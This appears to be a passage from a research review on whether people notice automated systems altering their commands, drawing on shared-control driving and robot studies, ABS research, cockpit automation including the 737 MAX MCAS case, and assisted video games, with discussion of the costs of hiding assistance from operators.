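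Drivers left the track less often with the smooth filter than with no filter, and their control ratings were not reliably lower. Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't compromise agency. This conclusion is a little too strong, because unassisted drivers had the highest average rating, and a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 29 and 25.

Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction, so drivers didn't have to work these out from the car's movement. The higher control ratings for the smooth filter therefore didn't depend on hiding its corrections. Oh and colleagues didn't test either filter without the arrows, so it isn't clear whether the arrows helped or hurt.

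The experimenters told all participants that they might receive AI assistance, so the 25 people who received none still rated the assistant's trustworthiness and competence. The smooth filter scored reliably higher than no filter on both measures, but the last-moment filter did not. Drivers also rated the last-moment filter less predictable than no filter, but this result deserves little weight because answers to the two predictability questions were barely consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.18, where 0.7 is a common minimum).

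The study came close to a proper test of detection, but Oh and colleagues don't report asking drivers whether an assistant had altered their commands. If they had removed the arrows and asked all 83 drivers, the answers from the 58 with a filter would have given a hit rate, and those from the other 25 a false-alarm rate.

### Showing the robot's guess

The racing arrows appeared only after the agent had acted. A display can instead show what the agent is trying to do, so people can correct it sooner. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four such displays in a study of 25 people who used a game controller to steer a robot arm. The robot guessed which object the person wanted and took more control as its confidence in the guess rose.

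The simple visual display drew a box around the robot's predicted target. The detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates and added labels and confidence scores. The simple spoken display named the predicted target whenever the prediction changed, while the detailed one read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%. Participants also used the robot with no display, and steered the arm without any help.

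Participants put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. In both tasks, the robot's guess was right more of the time and changed less often with any of the displays than with none. No display did reliably better than another on either measure. With a display, participants could presumably see or hear that the robot had picked the wrong bottle, then steer more clearly towards the right one.

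None of the displays showed the alteration itself. A box around the wrong bottle shows where the robot will pull the arm, but not how hard. The detailed displays came closer to showing it, because a higher confidence score also meant a larger α. Participants seem to have gained little from this extra information, perhaps because they could correct the robot once they knew its target.

Trust didn't improve as consistently as coordination. The only reliable increase over having no display came from the simple visual display in the sorting task, where average trust rose from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7. Participants' favourites also depended on the task:

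| Interface | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the target | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Target spoken aloud | 12% | 16% |
| Candidates and confidence spoken aloud | 0% | 8% |
| Robot help without a display | 8% | 4% |
| No robot help | 4% | 8% |

Each participant accounts for 4%, so the smaller differences mean little, but many people seem to have liked the confidence scores on a tidy table and not on a cluttered one. One participant, who had found the scores useful for shelving, said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Another found that the detailed spoken display kept them from concentrating. So a display can take up some of the attention that the robot's help was meant to free.

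Belsare and colleagues told participants which interface they were using, so the preferences and trust scores may partly reflect what people thought a good display should do. This is less likely to have affected the robot's guesses, although participants could have steered more deliberately when they knew a display was on.

### Signals that inform and signals that reassure

A signal can make people feel more in control without giving them any information about who is in control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key to brake it. Participants knew that on some trials the computer would stop the circle whatever they did. The computer did this on 90 of the 105 trials in each block.

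In one block, the circle flashed white on half of the automatic trials when participants pressed the key. In another, it flashed at random moments instead. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

| Trial | Block with flash on key press | Block with random flash |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, no flash | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Automatic, with flash | 6.1 | 5.5 |
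| Manual | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The flash on the key press raised the average rating by 0.26 points, about a quarter of the gap between automatic and manual trials. It didn't affect where the circle stopped, and participants pressed the key at about the same time with and without it. A random flash lowered the rating. In a second experiment, ratings didn't rise when a square beside the circle flashed on the key press, so the flash apparently has to come from the object people are trying to control.

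Participants should have drawn the opposite conclusion from the flash. The circle never flashed on manual trials, so the computer was always in charge when it did. Without a flash, there was a one in four chance that the participant was in charge (15 of the 60 trials). Nobody told participants this, and they evidently either didn't work it out or didn't use it when rating their control.

The ratings were also high on automatic trials, where participants controlled nothing. They averaged almost 6 out of 10, only about a point below those on manual trials. Telling people that a computer often takes over is not enough to let them recognise when it has.

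The flash did correctly show that the computer had registered the key press. The mistake was to treat this as a sign that the computer had obeyed it. To tell an operator about an alteration, a signal has to change when the agent alters a command, as the racing arrows did:

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows in the racing simulator | Direction and size of the alteration | Why the agent made it |
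| Box around an object | The robot's guess at the target | How strongly the robot will pull |
| Force on the steering wheel | That the automation wants to steer elsewhere | What it is steering towards |
| Flash on a key press | That the computer registered the press | Whether the press had any effect |

Average trust scores are a poor way to choose between such displays. Suppose a robot guesses the right target 80% of the time. With an informative display, users can tell when it is wrong, so they rate their trust at 6 out of 7 when the guess is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. With a merely reassuring display, they rate their trust at 5.5 whether the guess is right or wrong. The reassuring display gets the higher score even though it doesn't help users notice the robot's mistakes.

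### Whether to tell operators about the help

Designers have some reason to make an agent's help hard to notice. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people steered a dot better and felt more in control of it when a program secretly ignored some of their key presses. Racing drivers found an agent that made small, early changes more comfortable than one that took over conspicuously. Operators who don't have to follow the agent's every move can also keep their attention on the task.

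Nakashima and Kumada suggest that preserving operators' sense of agency could improve safety, because people who feel in control may stay involved enough to take over when an automated system fails. Their experiment didn't test this, because nobody had to take over. A person who wrongly believes that their key press stops the circle may stay alert but has little reason to check whether the brake still works.

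Undisclosed help can also give operators the wrong idea of their own skill. In Pan and colleagues' tracking task, an operator who didn't know the robot was helping would have seen an error of 0.8 centimetres and reasonably taken it as their own. If the help had then stopped without warning, the error would have grown to between 2.7 and 4.2 centimetres. The operator would probably notice that something had changed, but might look for a fault in the arm or blame a lapse of concentration.

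The racing study weakly suggests that assistance can slow learning even when people know about it. Unassisted drivers' average lap times kept improving into the last session, while both groups that had used filters got slower once the filters were removed. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two groups may have slowed only because the filters had made their middle session faster.

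George and colleagues point out that drivers remain legally responsible for partly automated cars even as they do less of the driving. Someone who doesn't know that an agent altered their steering can't explain an accident properly, and may accept blame for something the agent did. But knowing about the agent can also change how responsible a person feels. One driver felt less responsible after realising that the car could complete a manoeuvre without them, and when it seemed to force them into a move. Another felt more responsible because they didn't trust the unfamiliar system.

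Much of the dispute is about whether help must be secret to be beneficial, and the limited evidence suggests that it doesn't have to be. Inoue and colleagues' participants felt more in control with help they knew about, and the drivers with the smooth filter saw arrows pointing out each correction. If this holds more generally, designers gain little by hiding help from operators, who then lose the chance to learn what the machine does. That loss matters most where a mistake could injure someone, as with agents that steer surgical instruments.

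None of these robot and driving studies compared a group that knew about the help with a group that got the same help without knowing, so they can't show how much disclosure itself changes performance or trust.

Operators can also be told about alterations beforehand or as they happen. Telling them beforehand that an agent may alter their commands takes no attention during the task, but Nakashima and Kumada's participants were still poor at recognising when the computer was in charge. Announcing every detail as it happens can overwhelm people, as the detailed spoken display did. Belsare and colleagues recommend limiting spoken messages to brief cues when the robot's guess changes. A similar approach for alterations would be to explain the agent in advance and signal only the larger ones, though small alterations in the same direction would then add up without a signal.

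## Reports from cars, aircraft and games

Anti-lock brakes, autopilots and game assistance alter commands outside the laboratory, and their users often know little about how they work. Many of the experiments above tested whether people notice an agent at all, but users of these systems often notice that something odd has happened and then explain it wrongly. The evidence comes from accidents, surveys, test tracks and simulations, and little of it gives a proper detection rate.

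### A shaking brake pedal

Braking hard on a slippery road can stop a car's wheels from turning while the car keeps sliding, which leaves the driver with little steering. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and restores some of its brake pressure many times a second. This is a form of scaling, because the driver presses the pedal steadily but the brake receives a rapidly changing fraction of that command.

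According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, brake assist adds braking when it detects a fast, hard press of the pedal, because many drivers don't use all of their car's braking power in an emergency.

Electronic stability control can brake a car even when the driver hasn't touched the brake pedal. It compares the direction of the steering with the way the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct any mismatch. If the car runs wide on a left-hand bend, for example, braking the left rear wheel helps turn it left. Because the car goes the way the driver intended, the driver could easily credit their own steering.

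ABS was easier to feel, at least in the 1990s, when it commonly made the pedal vibrate. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, reported a telephone survey of about 3,500 US households, carried out in early 1999. Most drivers had heard of ABS, but few could answer questions about it:

| Question | Appropriate answer | Drivers who gave it |
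|---|---|---|
| When does ABS activate? | When the wheels begin to skid | 31.1% |
| Is it normal for the pedal to vibrate when ABS is active? | Yes | 33.5% |
| How do you stop an ABS car fastest on a smooth, dry road? | Press as hard as you can | 27.8% |
| What would you do if the pedal vibrated? | Keep up or increase the pressure | 42.1% |

On the second question, 45.9% thought that the vibration meant something was wrong. Among drivers who chose either answer, 42% were right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Drivers learned from the question that ABS was active, so it tested how they would interpret the vibration, not whether they would notice it.

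Knowledge seems to matter a good deal. Of drivers with household incomes above $75,000, 48.7% knew that the vibration was normal, compared with 21.0% of those below $30,000. Wealthier drivers are presumably no better at feeling the vibration, but they may have owned more cars with ABS or read more about it.

In some cars, the brake pedal could also drop when ABS activated. When the interviewers asked drivers what they would do if the pedal fell to the floor, 45.3% said they would pump it and 24.9% said they would take their foot off. Both responses interrupt braking if ABS is working normally. But a pedal can also sink to the floor because the brakes have lost pressure, and then pumping it is sensible. The two causes feel much the same to the driver, who has to decide which one is responsible.

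Many later systems gave weaker pedal feedback, which made them less alarming but also took away one of the few signs that ABS was active.

### What drivers did in an emergency

Drivers in a staged emergency behaved better than the survey answers suggest. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, had 245 people drive cars with either ABS or conventional brakes towards a junction on a test track, where a foam car pulled out in front of them. Afterwards, only 18% of drivers on a dry surface and 11% on a wet one thought the drive had been a brake test.

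In the video recordings, no drivers appeared to pump the ABS pedal or lift their foot because the vibration startled them. Drivers with ABS pressed the pedal for only about two seconds on average, so they had little time to wonder what the vibration meant, whereas drivers in the telephone survey had more time to think of a wrong response.

In a questionnaire after the drive, most participants said that they had not activated ABS. It would be easy to conclude that they hadn't noticed it, but most of them were probably right. ABS activated for 32% of the drivers who had it on the dry surface and 97% on the wet one. There were 192 drivers on the dry surface and 53 on the wet one, so even if every car had had ABS, it would have activated for about

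0.32 × 192 + 0.97 × 53 ≈ 113

of the 245 drivers, or 46%. The true number was lower because some cars had conventional brakes. Mazzae and colleagues don't separate the answers by brake system or surface, so their results give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. They also suspect that many drivers didn't know what to look for, since more than a third couldn't say what the letters "ABS" stood for.

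On the wet surface, drivers with ABS turned the steering wheel less sharply than those with conventional brakes. Mazzae and colleagues suggest that the drivers with ABS may have recognised that they could still steer. They could also have steered less sharply without recognising anything about the brakes, because a driver has no reason to turn the steering wheel further if the car is already responding. A driver whose wheels have locked may keep turning the steering wheel because the car doesn't respond.

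Drivers could benefit from antilock brakes (ABS) without understanding them. On the wet surface, every driver with conventional brakes hit the foam car, and ABS reduced crashes by 42%.

Misunderstanding could still cause harm in other situations. Early crash statistics, which partly prompted the research programme, showed that with ABS, fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 28%. The test-track results don't support one theory for the rise, that drivers reacted badly when ABS activated. Only two cars left the road completely, and Mazzae and colleagues couldn't attribute either case to ABS or to how the driver used it. A later analysis of crash data found that ABS seemed to reduce run-off-road crashes.

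### Blaming the car for the driver's own action

Many of the test-track drivers missed the brake pedal on their first attempt, whichever brakes they had. Hitting the accelerator instead looks very much like interference to the driver, because the car speeds up when they expect it to slow down. If they then press harder, it speeds up even more, which seems to confirm that the brakes have failed or that the car is driving itself.

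The car has carried out the driver's command exactly, so even a sincere report that it accelerated on its own is a false alarm. The mistake makes sense if people predict the result from what they meant to do rather than from what their foot did. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants were similarly unaware of where their hands had gone.

*Automation Confusion* (Cimolino, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists sudden unintended acceleration among accidents caused by confusing automation. This is misleading when the driver pressed the wrong pedal, because no agent altered the command. To distinguish a pedal error from an altered command, an investigator needs a record of the pedal presses as well as the driver's account.

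### From noticing to correcting in the cockpit

According to research cited by Cimolino and colleagues, pilots most often wanted to know what the cockpit automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A pilot who asks why the automation is doing something has already noticed the behavior.

Hourizi and Johnson (2004), in *Designing To Support Awareness*, measured how often people went from noticing a problem to correcting it. Thirty postgraduate students, none of them professional pilots, used a simulated Airbus A320 autopilot panel to follow instructions from air traffic control while handling checklists and other distractions. Four times during the descent, the autopilot changed the flight path on its own and took the plane away from the airport.

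The students knew that the automation might "assist" them by intervening, but not how. Hourizi and Johnson asked them to speak up if the plane did anything unexpected and recorded whether they corrected its path. One group of ten had only the normal display. For a second group, the symbol of the plane also grew and shrank when the autopilot intervened. For a third, the symbol hinted at the plane's next movement by first moving slightly in the opposite direction.

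| Signal | Noticed | Corrected | Corrected, as a share of noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal display only | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 17% |
| Symbol swells and shrinks | 25 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 12% |
| Symbol hints at the direction | 19 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 47% |

Students noticed twice as many interventions with the swelling symbol as with the normal display, but corrected only one more. The direction hint looks more useful, since students who had it corrected nearly half of the interventions they noticed. However, the differences in corrections weren't statistically significant, and two of the ten students in that group made seven of its nine corrections.

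Hourizi and Johnson assume that students who reported an intervention without correcting it hadn't understood it well enough. Some may have understood it but been too busy to correct it, or unsure how to use the panel. Every flight included an intervention, so the experiment doesn't show how often students would have reported a problem on a normal flight.

Students with the normal display noticed four of the first 20 interventions and eight of the last 20. Hourizi and Johnson think noticing one intervention made people watch more closely for the next. A pilot who encounters only one unexpected intervention in years of flying has had no earlier one to put them on alert.

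### A function the pilots didn't know about

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Cimolino and colleagues report that pilots received no training on MCAS and didn't know it existed. On Lion Air flight 610, faulty sensor data activated MCAS, surprising the pilots, who were unable to disengage it. The flight was the first of two on the 737 MAX that crashed after MCAS activated wrongly.

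MCAS left the pilot's control column command unchanged and added its own input through the trim, which adjusts the aircraft's tail to push the nose up or down separately from the column. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' simulated surgical tool, the agent's force is added to the operator's. Suppose a pilot pulls the column hard enough to raise the nose by 3 degrees a second, while the trim pushes it down by 2. The nose rises by only 1 degree a second, and the pilot has to pull hard enough for 5 to get 3. To the pilot, the aircraft seems not to be responding properly, even though the column is working.

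The pilots' surprise implies that they noticed something was wrong, but it doesn't show whether they connected the nose's movement with the trim. They could hardly have blamed MCAS, because they had never heard of it. Pilots who knew about it could at least have considered the right explanation.

A general warning might not have been enough, though. The students in Hourizi and Johnson's study knew that the automation might intervene, and with the normal display they still corrected only two of 40 interventions. Trained pilots would probably do better than students at a desk, but they would also need to know how to recognise the function and what to do about it.

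### Players who couldn't tell what they controlled

Some commercial games also help players with their controls. Cimolino and Graham mention *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, which can steer a player's kart when it is about to leave the track, and console shooting games that help players aim. Mistakes in a game are harmless, so games are a convenient place to watch people work out what they control.

Cimolino and colleagues recruited ten adults who had played less than 100 hours of video games in their lives. Each played two games for about 15 minutes, using only the spacebar. In *Ninja Showdown*, a version of rock, paper, scissors, pressing the spacebar made the player's character attack with a sword. Otherwise, the program chose a bomb or a dart. In a recreation of the cave-exploring game *Spelunky*, the character ran and jumped by itself, and pressing the spacebar made it use whichever item the program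 had selected: a whip, a rope or a bomb.

The researchers told players in advance that the character could do some things on its own. Tutorials explained what the spacebar did, and symbols on the screen showed what the program was about to do. Nine of the ten players still became confused about what they controlled.

Most players claimed some of the program's actions as their own. Eight believed at some point that the spacebar made the *Spelunky* character jump or pick things up, actions only the program could trigger. One tapped along with the jumps and described an "instinct" that she was causing them, although she had also seen the character jump without her input. Another pressed the left or right side of the spacebar to steer. She knew this shouldn't make a difference, but it sometimes seemed to work.

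Coincidences made these beliefs hard to shake. One player in *Ninja Showdown* guessed that the B key would produce a bomb, pressed it, and saw a bomb. Suppose the program chooses a bomb half the time when the player doesn't press the spacebar. Someone who tries the B key in three rounds will then see at least one bomb with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. What the player needs to know is how much difference the key makes:

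P(bomb | B pressed) − P(bomb | B not pressed) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

A player who presses B every time never learns how often the same outcome would occur without the press. Players who sometimes pressed the keys and sometimes held back to watch had the most accurate ideas about the games. Operators of real machines may not be able to hold back in this way. For example, a driver can't safely let go of the wheel halfway round a bend to find out whether the lane-keeping system is steering.

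Players also made the opposite mistake and disowned actions they had caused. One pressed the spacebar to hit a snake with the whip, but the program had selected a bomb, so the character threw that instead. She noticed the mismatch but concluded too much from it, saying "I'm not in control of this avatar," although her key press had triggered the throw. Another player expected the spacebar to produce a bomb in *Ninja Showdown*. When it kept producing a sword, as it was supposed to, she decided that she controlled neither character.

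The symbols meant to explain the program sometimes added to the confusion. Five players believed the thought bubble beside their own character predicted the opponent's attack. They based their moves on it and were surprised when they lost. In Belsare and colleagues' study, robot users benefited from seeing the robot's guess, but it appeared as a box drawn around a real object, which is harder to misread than a thought bubble.

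Cimolino and colleagues warn that they can't separate confusion about the automation from confusion about the games. They chose people with almost no gaming experience and had no comparison group that played without automation. Nine of the ten players said they would have preferred to play without it, but when one of these tried *Spelunky* with full manual control, she couldn't get past the first few platforms. The players were also explaining their reasoning aloud while they played, and the researchers kept asking what they thought each key did, so some may have come up with explanations they wouldn't otherwise have formed.

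*Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (2026) presents *GamePals*, a software framework that lets people share control of existing commercial games with either another person or a program. Someone who plays with both kinds of help over time could credit or blame either partner, and may have no practical way to find out what they can do alone.

### Which alterations people report

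Accidents and complaints give a distorted picture of how often people notice alterations. Suppose an agent alters 10,000 commands, and 100 of these alterations cause trouble. Operators notice 5% of the harmless alterations and 80% of the troublesome ones. They then report 1% of the harmless ones they noticed and 90% of the troublesome ones:

| | Harmless | Troublesome |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations | 9,900 | 100 |
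| Noticed | 495 | 80 |
| Reported | 5 | 72 |

Operators missed about 94% of all alterations, and only 1% of alterations caused trouble. The 77 reports make both noticing and trouble look far more common, because they include only alterations that operators noticed, 94% of which caused trouble. They also leave out the 20 troublesome alterations that nobody noticed, which may be the most worth knowing about.

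Accident investigations can uncover some of these, but accidents are an unusual sample too. The public hears more often about an autopilot that a crew failed to correct in time than about one that a crew switched off within seconds. Accidents can show that a particular misunderstanding is possible and dangerous, but not how common it is.

Hindsight also changes people's accounts. A driver who feels the brake pedal shudder might blame a rough road at the time, then remember it as ABS after reading the manual. Once investigators know which system failed, the signs that pointed to it can seem obvious, even if the crew had to pick them out from many others.

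Mazzae and colleagues point out that police reports and crash databases rarely show when a driver braked or steered, or whether ABS activated, but the sensors in their test cars recorded all of this. Such recordings can show that a driver pressed the wrong pedal or that software altered a command, but not what the driver noticed. Finding that out still requires asking the driver, preferably before telling them what the recording contains.
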